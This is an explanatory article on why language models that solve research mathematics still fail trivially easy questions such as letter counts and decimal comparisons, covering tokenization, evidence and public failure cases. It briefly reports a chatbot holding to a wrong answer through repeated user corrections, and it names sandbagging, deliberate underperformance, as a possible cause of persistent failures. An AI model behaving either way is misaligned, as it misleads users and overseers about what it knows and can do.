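# What failures on trivially easy cases reveal about capable AI systems

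## What counts as a trivially easy case, and how a language model answers one

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, basing each piece on all the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models' abilities are uneven, so one that solves research problems in mathematics may still miscount the letters in an ordinary word. Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier".

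The hard end is easiest to document in mathematics. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI systems, maintains a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule) called FrontierMath. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest ones take days. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, had reached 97.6%, according to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

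FrontierMath requires only a final answer that a program can check, while First Proof (2026), a non-profit project, requires full written solutions. In October 2026, First Proof gave five AI systems ten research problems and 24 hours, with no human help, and thirty experts graded the anonymized results. GPT-6 Astra by itself got seven right. Problems that no mathematician has solved remain much harder. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open conjectures and allowed each AI system $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them (3%).

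One easy question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. The question comes from a benchmark of elementary questions that Google researchers published in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that several models from different companies get it wrong.

### Easy for whom

A trivially easy case is a short question with a checkable answer that most adults get right without expertise. Counting the e's in a novel takes no expertise, but it doesn't qualify because most adults would lose count, and a wrong total from a model would surprise nobody. Asking whether a poem is moving doesn't qualify either, because nobody can check the answer.

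One trivially easy question is how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". The answer is four. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode answered three, spelled the word aloud correctly, and kept answering three through several rounds of correction. Another easy question is whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The answer is 9.8, which equals 9.80. A trivially easy case can also be a practical choice. For example, someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash fifty metres away asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car has to be there.

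The video also shows how a failure can be attributed to the wrong model. In the clip, ChatGPT said its underlying model was GPT-6. An OpenAI employee then told the video's author that the voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so in this case. The clip is therefore evidence about GPT-Live-1 and about how OpenAI decides which questions go to which model, not about GPT-6.

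"Easy" in the definition means easy by human standards, and Kelly and colleagues openly built their benchmark on those standards. A seed question qualified only if it was simple to explain, people could solve it with common sense or perception, and a failure by a leading model would look absurd. That last condition concerns what people expect of a model. At least one of five models also had to have missed the question at least once in four attempts. Because the researchers selected easy questions that models had missed, an error rate on the benchmark would be a poor estimate of the error rate on easy questions in general.

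Among people, success on a hard task is good evidence of success on easier ones. Anyone who can prove a theorem in number theory can also compare two decimals, because schools teach decimals years earlier and the theorem builds on them. If a mathematician said that 9.11 was larger than 9.8, colleagues would suspect tiredness or a more serious problem. A language model did not acquire its abilities in that order, and there is no particular reason to expect the same tasks to be easy for it and for people. A pocket calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers but cannot identify a mug in a picture, and nobody finds this surprising. The comparison is limited, because nobody asks a calculator to identify mugs, whereas language models answer most easy questions correctly, so people come to rely on them for such questions and are surprised by the remaining errors.

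The meaning of a wrong answer depends on its cause. A systematic flaw is a stable cause that makes a model fail a whole class of cases, including new ones that an observer can predict. A quirk is a failure tied to one wording, item or run that does not carry over to similar cases. If a model miscounts the e's in "seventeen" because of how it handles repeated letters generally, it should also have trouble with "bookkeeper", but not if the miscount was an accident of one conversation. A single transcript fits both explanations, so separating them takes repeated runs and altered questions.

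*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), classifies failures differently. It distinguishes fundamental failures, which stem from a model's architecture and appear across many tasks, from limitations in particular domains and from robustness problems, where a small change to a question changes the result. The fundamental failures are systematic flaws in the sense above. Robustness problems are harder to classify, because a model that gets a question right in one wording and wrong in another may have either a quirk or a systematic flaw. A stable tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first, for example, is a systematic flaw that causes an error whenever the wording triggers it. The survey treats biases of this sort as fundamental in origin and as robustness problems in their effects.

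### From text to tokens

Before a language model computes anything, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. A token is usually a word or a piece of a word, and each one has an identification number in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Vocabularies often contain 100,000 or more tokens. A common way to build one is to start with single characters or bytes, find the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merge that pair into a new token, and repeat. As a result, frequent strings become single tokens and rare ones stay split into several.

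Suppose someone types a question about the word "seventeen". One tokenizer might store the whole word as a single token, numbered 61204 (the numbers here are made up). Another might split it into "sevent" and "een", numbered 9311 and 478. Either way, the model receives numbers that don't show that the word has nine letters or that four of them are e. This is roughly like a person reading the numeral 17, who knows at once which word it stands for but has to recall the spelling before counting the e's.

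Models can learn spellings from the dictionaries, rhymes and spelling lessons in their training text, but they have to recall a spelling that a person can read off the page. Not seeing letters can't fully explain the voice clip, because ChatGPT had just spelled the word out letter by letter and still got the count wrong.

Models split numbers the same way, and in many of them 9.11 becomes "9", "." and "11". For pictures, a common design instead uses an additional network to divide the image into small patches and convert each patch into numbers. The model therefore receives the picture of the coffee mugs as a grid of patches, without a list of objects.

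### Through the layers to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and large ones have dozens of layers. The model first replaces each token's ID number with a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers learned in training. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

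Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. At the end of the question about "seventeen", a head computes a weight for every position up to that point, forms a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. This is how the end of the question gets access to the word and to the letter that the user asked about. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the outcome to the stream. If x is the stream at one position, a layer does roughly this:

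x′ = x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Real models also rescale the vectors along the way. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so researchers can inspect the vector at a middle layer and work out what the layers up to that point have contributed.

A language model generates each token with a forward pass, which is one run of the input through all its layers. The number of layers is fixed, so a model with 80 layers goes through 80 rounds of attention and MLP for each token, whether it is asked for the capital of France or the number of e's in a word. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, the model cannot complete it in one pass.

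At the last position a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. If the only two tokens are "three", with a logit of 2, and "four", with a logit of 1, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 73% and 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 88% and 12%.

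Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in this example it returns "three" on every run. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 it returns the correct "four" about once in four attempts. Two people can therefore ask the same question and post genuine screenshots of different answers. A hundred greedy runs give essentially the same answer, so they can't show whether the model puts 73% or 99% of the probability on the wrong token.

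Once the procedure has settled on a token, the token joins the text and the next forward pass begins.

### Reasoning and tools

A single pass has a fixed depth, but a model can work around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, because each new token becomes input for later passes. Reasoning, also called chain of thought, is text a model writes for itself before its final answer. To count the e's in "seventeen", it might write "s; e, one; v; e, two; n; t; e, three; e, four; n". Each pass then has to handle only one letter and a running total, whereas an immediate answer would require the whole count at once. Writing the letters separately also puts them in separate tokens.

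Writing all this text takes time and costs money, so many providers offer a reasoning effort setting that controls how much of it the model writes. The setting matters when comparing results. OpenAI notes that the scores in its launch post are the maximum at any effort, so the 97.6% on Tier 4 is the best result from the settings it tried. Someone who types a quick question into a chat window may well get a lower setting.

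A model that can run code doesn't have to count letters within its own network. It can write a line of code that counts the e's in a string, and the program returns 4. The model still has to recognise that the question calls for the tool and copy the word correctly. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI lets a model run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time and use up to a million tokens per problem.

Developers can also put the model inside a harness, software that breaks a problem into steps, checks the work and calls the model many times. In First Proof's October test, a harness called ProofCouncil, with GPT-6 Astra as its base model, solved nine of the ten problems, while the model alone solved seven. The harness cost $1,888, compared with $36 for the model alone. The choice of harness can make an even larger difference. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must find its way through unfamiliar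 puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to the provider's own software, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

The contrast between success on hard problems and failure on easy ones is therefore partly due to different test conditions. It makes little sense to compare a voice model's instant reply with another model's score using Python and a million tokens. Equal conditions would probably shrink the contrast but not remove it, since Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text.

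### From answers to a score

FrontierMath gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one, and the score is the average over all questions. Two of the 43 problems in Tier 4 are public, and Epoch AI normally reports results on the other 41. Answering 40 of those 41 correctly gives a score of 97.6%, so a single problem changes the score by 2.4 percentage points. Faulty questions can also affect the score. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed another seven.

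Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, with every problem solved. 量子位 explains that this means each one has been solved by at least one AI system in at least one attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining problem, but it could still fail a problem that an older model had solved, and its score of 97.6% suggests that it did.

An average also doesn't show where the errors fall. Two models might both average 95% on a hundred easy questions, one by failing the same five on every run and the other by failing each question about one time in twenty. If the five questions that always fail have some feature in common, that would be a reason to look for a systematic flaw. Errors scattered evenly over the whole set would look more like chance in the sampling.

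## What a failure on an easy question can and cannot prove

When a model that proves theorems miscounts the letters in a word, some people conclude that it never understood the mathematics either. Versions of this argument appear throughout public debate about AI, including a long dispute between the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who understands a subject can solve its easy cases.
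2. The model fails an easy case.
3. So the model does not understand the subject.
4. So its success on hard cases in the subject comes from something other than understanding.

A single failure on an easy question would prove that a system doesn't understand a subject only if anyone who understands a subject always solves its easy cases, which is false even of people. A mathematician can get a restaurant bill wrong. It is much more plausible that anyone who understands a subject nearly always solves its easy cases. In that case, a single failure is only evidence against understanding, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often a competent system would fail and on how someone found the failure.

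The argument also holds only if the easy and hard cases test the same ability. If spelling and number theory draw on different abilities, miscounting the letters in a word is weak evidence about a model's number theory.

### A single ladder of difficulty

Premise 1 sounds right because, in many subjects, people who can answer hard questions can also answer easier ones. The sociologist Louis Guttman made this idea precise in the 1940s. In a Guttman scale, items are ordered so that anyone who passes one item also passes all the easier ones. The table below shows five invented people who fit such a scale and an invented model that does not.

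| | Compare 9.11 and 9.8 | Add two fractions | Solve a quadratic equation | Prove a theorem in number theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Person B | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Person C | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Person D | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Person E | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model | fail | pass | pass | pass |

Four items allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns of passes and failures, and only five of these fit the scale. The people's patterns all fit, so you can work out which items each person passed from their total score. The model has the same score as Person D, so a teacher who knew only the score would expect it to compare decimals correctly and fail the proof.

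Guttman measured how well a scale fits with a coefficient of reproducibility:

R = 1 − (number of wrongly predicted answers) / (number of all answers)

The model's row differs from the expected row in two places, and the table has 24 answers, so R is about 0.92, above the usual threshold of 0.90 for an acceptable scale. A scale can therefore fit a group well and still be badly wrong about one member, especially one that learned in a different order.

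For years, AI systems have failed at tasks people find easy while succeeding at tasks people find hard. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, mentions systems that solved college-level mathematics problems but could fail to add seven ones. In *CipherBank* (2025), a test of code-breaking, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded 80% of the messages in Rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. It decoded only 18% of the messages that were written backwards, which most people would find far easier.

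The best-known observation of this kind is Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in the 1980s that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, while a one-year-old's perception and movement were very hard to reproduce. He argued that seeing and walking feel effortless because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are not especially good at it. This may help explain why models still have trouble with pictures of coffee mugs, but not why they have trouble with letters or decimals, which are recent inventions that children learn at school.

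Even if tasks don't fall on a single scale of difficulty, easy failures can still be informative, because some abilities logically require others and aren't just taught after them. The school method for multiplying long numbers includes adding single digits, so a system that could not add digits could not be using that method. An easy failure can therefore count against a particular explanation of a hard success, but only if it shows that the system can't perform the step, and one wrong answer isn't enough to show that.

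### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. As Firestone points out, a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". But someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

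Psychologists tell a lack of competence from a failure of performance by removing whatever might be hiding the competence. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed infants puppet shows that required no movement from them, the infants looked longer at objects that floated without support. They expected objects to fall, so dropping their toys had been a failure of performance.

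The same method can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, this strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

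Firestone similarly recommends "species-fair" comparisons between people and machines, which sometimes means testing people under the machine's limitations. For example, a fairer human counterpart to a model that counts letters instantly might be a person who hears a long word, can't write it down and has to answer at once.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) avoids the word "knowledge", which is awkward to apply to a neural network. It instead defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and lists three kinds of "auxiliary factor" that can make a competent model fail.

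A model can fail a test because the test demands something unrelated to the ability being measured. To test whether a model has learned English grammar, researchers can ask it which of two sentences is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or they can check which sentence it gives the higher probability. Hu and Frank, whose experiments Millière and Rathkopf describe, found that checking the probabilities often gave better results. The models had learned grammar that their answers did not reliably show. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example with false-belief tests, which ask what a person with mistaken information will think. A model without chat training may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

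A shortage of computation can also cause such a failure. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can process its internal state repeatedly before it answers. In one test, the model had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model ranked "jars" higher, but after more rounds it ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher. Chain of thought can have the same effect in ordinary models.

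The last is interference inside the network. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used for clock times. The network developed a general method, but it still got new sums wrong because answers it had memorised earlier interfered with the method until later training removed them.

Whether a task demand is trivial depends on the system being tested. Webb and colleagues found that language models did well on letter-string analogies, in which one string changes and the model has to change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and performance dropped. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool. If that is right, the drop is weak evidence about the models' ability to reason by analogy. The same defence fails when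 a model miscounts the e's in "seventeen", because counting is the ability being tested.

People also make mistakes, which is easy to forget when a machine makes one. The philosopher Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this bias threatens comparisons between neural networks and people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a possible example, in which researchers expect near-perfect scores from a model before they credit it with human-like grammar, but treat human errors as mere slips.

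The opposite risk is excusing every failure, since anyone can say afterward that the prompt was bad or that the model needed more time. The Nim experiment suggests that whoever blames an auxiliary factor should name it, remove it, and see whether the failure goes away.

A slogan from the days of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. I think both halves are too strong. On this view, if one prompt out of ten gets a good answer, the model had the knowledge and the other nine prompts failed to bring it out. But a model that guesses which of two decimals is larger is right half the time, so one correct answer proves very little. Five correct answers on different pairs are much better evidence, because a guesser would manage that only about 3% of the time. No number of failures proves absence, but failures under many fair conditions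 can make it very probable.

### Successes can mislead as well

A model can also succeed at a task without being competent at it. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that answers addition problems from a giant table of memorised sums. It would get every sum in the table right but could not handle a new one, so it would not be competent at addition. They add that researchers already question language models' successes in this way far more readily than they consider that a failure might hide competence.

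A system can also succeed by using a shortcut, a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a post in the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's newsletter, describes a system that successfully classified skin cancers from photographs. One of its important cues was a ruler, which photographers had included less often in pictures of harmless growths.

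*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) develops this worry into a more careful argument from easy failures. An exam can test a person's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and a good exam tests for the usual ones. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may answer every exam question correctly and still get the concept wrong. The paper's experiments on literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases found this pattern often, even in models with high benchmark scores. This argument doesn't require a single scale of difficulty, because an odd failure on an easy case suggests that the exam was unsuitable for testing that system's understanding.

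But it supports less than step 4 of the original argument. Memorisation can't explain how GPT-6 Astra settled two of Erdős's open conjectures, since no solutions existed to memorise. A critic could still say the model used an unhuman method. Millière and Rathkopf call dismissing a method for that reason alone "mechanistic chauvinism", and propose asking instead how general and flexible the method is. I think that is the better question. A failure on an easy question may expose a gap in what a method covers, but a method with gaps can still produce real proofs.

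### A theory of which easy tasks fail

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict failures in advance rather than interpret them afterwards. Developers train language models mainly on autoregression, which means predicting the next word of a text, usually one from the internet. McCoy and colleagues expected this training to leave traces even when a model does a quite different task. They compare this to human back pain, which some biologists attribute to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

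Their central prediction is that accuracy falls when the correct answer is an improbable string of text. This should happen even when a fixed rule determines the answer and probability ought to be irrelevant. Bayes' rule shows why:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The last factor is the prior, which here means how probable the answer is as a piece of text. The factor before it is the likelihood, or how well the answer fits the question. If a system has mastered the rule, the likelihood of every wrong answer is zero and the prior makes no difference. If it has learned the rule only roughly, several answers fit to some degree, and the prior can determine which one the system gives.

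One test sentence decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 ended it with "own". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "own" is 99 times as probable as "owl" in that position. If the model's decoding favours "owl" by 9 to 1, "own" is still 11 times as probable overall. If the decoding favours "owl" by 9,999 to 1, "owl" is 101 times as probable. The same preference for ordinary text therefore causes an error only when the decoding favours "owl" too weakly to outweigh it.

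In their main cipher experiment, McCoy and colleagues encoded sentences in Rot13. They used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how probable each decoded sentence was, and they kept the encoded inputs about equally probable across the groups. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the improbable ones. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. In translating from Pig Latin into English, it got 83% of the probable sentences right and 28% of the improbable ones.

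The owl sentence comes from a more specific test. The researchers took ordinary sentences and replaced one word in each with a similar-looking but unlikely one. Their theory predicted that the models would fail and that their wrong answer would be the ordinary sentence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that rare tasks would be harder than common ones of the same complexity. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. It sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which suggests that reversing an order is not harder in itself. In a large sample of web text, the phrase "alphabetical order" was about 150 times as common as its reverse, while the two numerical orders were about equally common.

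These numbers don't estimate how often GPT-4 failed at easy questions, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which they expected models to struggle. Decoding a whole sentence of Rot13 also barely counts as trivially easy, since it takes a person patience. Reversing a short list of words comes closer. In the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which covers five models, the researchers stress that they claim only that some cases are harder than others for a model, not that models can't do the harder ones.

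The follow-up paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to reason would remove the effect, using o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On shift ciphers, the family that includes Rot13, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did much better than GPT-4 overall, but its error rate was still more than six times as high for the least probable answers as for the most probable.

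The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. When McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", the model again did much better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

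These models are now old. A September 2026 test of newer models bears on the same prediction, though it uses images. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, generated 781 pictures of scenes with a misspelled word on a sign, label or product, such as "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. They asked 15 models to read exactly what was printed. The models replaced the misspelling with the correctly spelled word in 8% to 59% of the clear images. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 19%.

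Two other results fit the Bayesian account. Blurring the word, which weakens the evidence for the odd spelling, raised GPT-5.5's replacement rate to 40%. Covering the rest of the scene with grey, which removes much of the reason to expect the ordinary word, lowered the older GPT-5.2's rate from 30% to 11%. Reasoning did not reliably reduce replacements. In the smallest of three pairs of Qwen models, the reasoning version replaced the word 38% of the time, compared with 19% for the non-reasoning version.

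Cheng and colleagues did not test GPT-6, and they built their images to provoke this error, so the rates are weak evidence about reading in general. Still, the preference for the expected answer that McCoy and colleagues first measured in earlier models evidently persists in later ones.

The theory probably explains one family of the familiar easy failures, while others have different causes. It would predict that a model tells someone to walk to a car wash fifty metres away, since "walk" is the usual advice for such a short distance. It would also predict errors on well-known puzzles with one altered detail. It's much less clear why "three" should be a more probable answer than "four" when a model is asked how many e's are in "seventeen".

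### How searching for failures changes the evidence

The weaker version of premise 1 treats a failure as evidence, and a small calculation shows how strong that evidence can be. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a model may or may not have learned the rule for comparing decimals, and an observer starts with a probability of 0.3 that the rule is missing. Without the rule, the model fails a random question with probability 0.6. With the rule, it still slips with probability 0.02. The observer draws one question at random, and the model fails it:

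P(missing | failure) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.18 / 0.194 ≈ 0.93

The common reaction to an absurd mistake is not foolish, because one failure raises the probability that the model lacks the rule from 0.3 to 0.93. The increase is this large because a model without the rule fails 30 times as often as a model with it.

If an awkward format makes even a model with the rule fail 30% of the time, the ratio drops from 30 to 2 and the resulting probability is only 0.46. The result also depends on the starting probability. An observer who has already watched the model compare thousands of decimals correctly might start at 0.01, and a failure with a ratio of 30 would then raise the probability to only 0.23.

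Now suppose the observer tries 500 prompts and posts a failure without mentioning the other prompts. What the audience learns is that at least one of 500 attempts failed. A model without the rule is practically certain to fail at least once. A model with the rule is too, because the chance of 500 correct answers in a row is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Both hypotheses predict the post almost equally well, so the probability that the rule is missing stays at about 0.3. The effect sets in well before 500 prompts:

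| Prompts tried before posting a failure | Probability that the rule is missing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.30 |

The calculation assumes that slips on different prompts are independent. If slips tend to occur together, 500 prompts give fewer than 500 separate chances of finding one, so the search weakens the evidence somewhat less.

The failures people share can be unrepresentative even if nobody cheats. When many people each ask a chatbot one question and only the person with the silliest answer posts it, the public sees the worst of many answers, even though no individual searched for it. A forum comment on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* makes the related complaint that people like to share good samples, but critics like to share bad ones even more. Successes chosen from many attempts mislead in the same way.

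Reporting the total number of failures solves this problem. In this example, a model without the rule would fail about 300 of the 500 prompts, and a model with it would fail about 10. With the full count, a reader could tell the two apart almost with certainty, but the single screenshot is nearly useless for this.

Selecting hard tasks distorts comparisons less than it distorts error rates. McCoy and colleagues searched for tasks that are difficult for models, which inflates the error rates, but they then compared probable and improbable answers within the same task. Choosing a hard task doesn't by itself make one group of answers harder than the other.

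A failure found by searching can also suggest a hypothesis. According to Song and colleagues, research on reasoning failures typically starts with simple tests that expose a glaring error, then moves to larger evaluations that check how general the error is. The example that prompted the hypothesis should not then count as confirming it.

### Five tests for an easy failure

Five questions help to separate a systematic flaw from a quirk.

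A single failure doesn't show how often a model gets a question wrong. A model that fails once in a hundred runs has a different problem from one that fails ninety times. The runs need random sampling, since greedy decoding would only repeat the mistake. The forum comment on GPT-3 describes people sharing failures where sampling several answers and ranking them would have given the right one almost every time. Even a repeated failure shows only that the model reliably fails this question, which could still be due to a quirk of the wording.

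Rewording the question can help identify the cause of a failure. If the error disappears when "seventeen" moves to the start of the sentence, the wording was at least part of the cause. If the error persists across many phrasings and also affects other words with repeated letters, a counting problem becomes more likely. However, deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, could also produce repeated failures that persist after rewording, even though the model has the ability.

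A failure that models from several companies share is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. It may come from something the models have in common, such as the transformer design, similar tokenizers or overlapping training text.

A shared failure can still have different causes. One model might miscount the e's in "seventeen" because it misremembers the spelling, and another because it spells the word correctly but loses track of the total. When a question has only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must give the same wrong answer. Identical error rates can also mislead. In the test by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and a small Qwen model each replaced 19.46% of the misspellings. But GPT-5.5 made other reading errors in only 2% of the images and the Qwen model in 18%, so the small model's trouble with reading was evidently broader.

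Researchers can look for a failure's internal cause by finding where in the network a correct intermediate result is lost or overridden. This can show whether the network lacks a rule or has one that another process blocks, as in the small network that learned modular addition. A part that is active during the error may not be causing it, so researchers have to change that part and see whether the answer changes too.

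Does the explanation predict new failures? I think this is the most informative of the five questions, because an explanation invented afterwards can fit any list of errors. Before anyone runs the model, whoever proposes the explanation has to name new questions the model will get wrong, and preferably similar ones it will get right. McCoy and colleagues did this with their altered sentences and also predicted what the wrong answers would be. Someone who blames the miscount in "seventeen" on repeated letters should name both words like "bookkeeper" that the model will miscount and words of the same length that it will count correctly.

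## Well-known failures in public chatbots and what became of them

In the summer of 2024, people began asking chatbots how many r's there are in "strawberry". ChatGPT told many of them there were two, but the correct answer is three. On 19 June, w_c_online (2024) reproduced the error in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, and fixed it by adding one line to the prompt.

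By August the question had gone viral. In *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, the blogger legoktm (2024) describes a popular post in which ChatGPT answered two and said it was sure when asked. When the user then asked about "straw" and "berry" separately, ChatGPT counted one r in the first and two in the second, added them to get three, and concluded that the whole word still had only two. When legoktm asked the first question, the answer was again two.

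These early reports name ChatGPT but not which of its several models was used. *The cosmic jam from whence it came* (2024), posted on the linguistics blog Language Log on 26 September, names the model as GPT-4o, and the answer is still two. That December, the blog's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024) reported that ChatGPT had badly miscounted the e's in a sentence from the Declaration of Independence, even though the same conversation contains the line of Python that counts them.

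The other famous question of 2024 came from Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI. According to *Large Language Models Fail Basic Math*, Goodside asked GPT-4o "9.11 and 9.9——which is bigger?" and it answered 9.11. The question is slightly ambiguous, since version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, but few people would read it that way without a hint. Reviewers soon adopted this kind of question. Beebom's *Llama 3.1 vs ChatGPT 4o*, a comparison of two leading models from that summer, opens with a test called "Find the Bigger Number".

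### Blueberry and the launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and promoted it with results from a Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament, among other hard tests. Within hours, Bluesky users were asking it how many b's there are in "blueberry". It told Michael Paulauski that there were three, but there are two. Kieran Healy posted a longer conversation in which ChatGPT kept answering three despite his repeated objections. Sherwood News' *GPT-5 a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything that sucks at spelling* (2025) reproduces Healy's post and another failure from that day, in which a list of US states with an r in their names included Indiana and Illinois. Meyer, in *The GPT-5 Launch Was Concerning*, got the blueberry error too, but called it stupid to conclude from one cherry-picked word that human-level AI would never arrive.

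It was unclear which model had made the mistake. ChatGPT now had a router, which sent each question to either a reasoning model or a faster one. On 8 August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the router had been broken for part of the previous day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The screenshots might therefore have shown only what happened when easy questions went to the wrong model.

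Max Woolf, a data scientist who blogs as minimaxir (2025), tested this by repeatedly asking ten models the same questions, with default settings and no other instructions. Woolf first asked each model 100 times how many r's are in "strawberry". Nine made no mistakes, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answered two and sometimes four. Woolf then asked each model 274 times how many b's are in "blueberry". Most again made no mistakes, but GPT-5 Chat was often wrong. One of its answers counted a third b by misspelling the word as "blueberrby". Many of its correct answers started with three b's and changed to two after listing the letters.

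GPT-5 Chat made the same mistakes when Woolf bypassed ChatGPT and queried it directly through OpenAI's programming interface, so the broken router can't have been the whole explanation. Most of the models in the test had no trouble, which is evidence against the many commenters who had dismissed the failure by saying that language models receive tokens instead of letters and so can't count letters at all. As minimaxir points out, that limitation should affect every model. Healy had also tried writing the word in several ways, including with the letters separated, and still got three.

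### Cranberry, and a video about "seventeen"

On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that "at long last" the chatbot could count the r's in "strawberry". Other users replied with "cranberry", which also has three r's, and one posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT found only one. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple 'how many "r"s …' test* (2026) reports trying both words on GPT-5.5, which counted three r's in "strawberry" but two in "cranberry". 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many 'R's are in 'strawberry'* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly counted one in "cranberry".

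The same announcement said that ChatGPT now handled the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash. 9to5Google found that it did, but on the same day ChatGPT still advised TechRadar's reporter to walk. The reporters may have used different wordings or settings, but neither article gives enough detail to tell.

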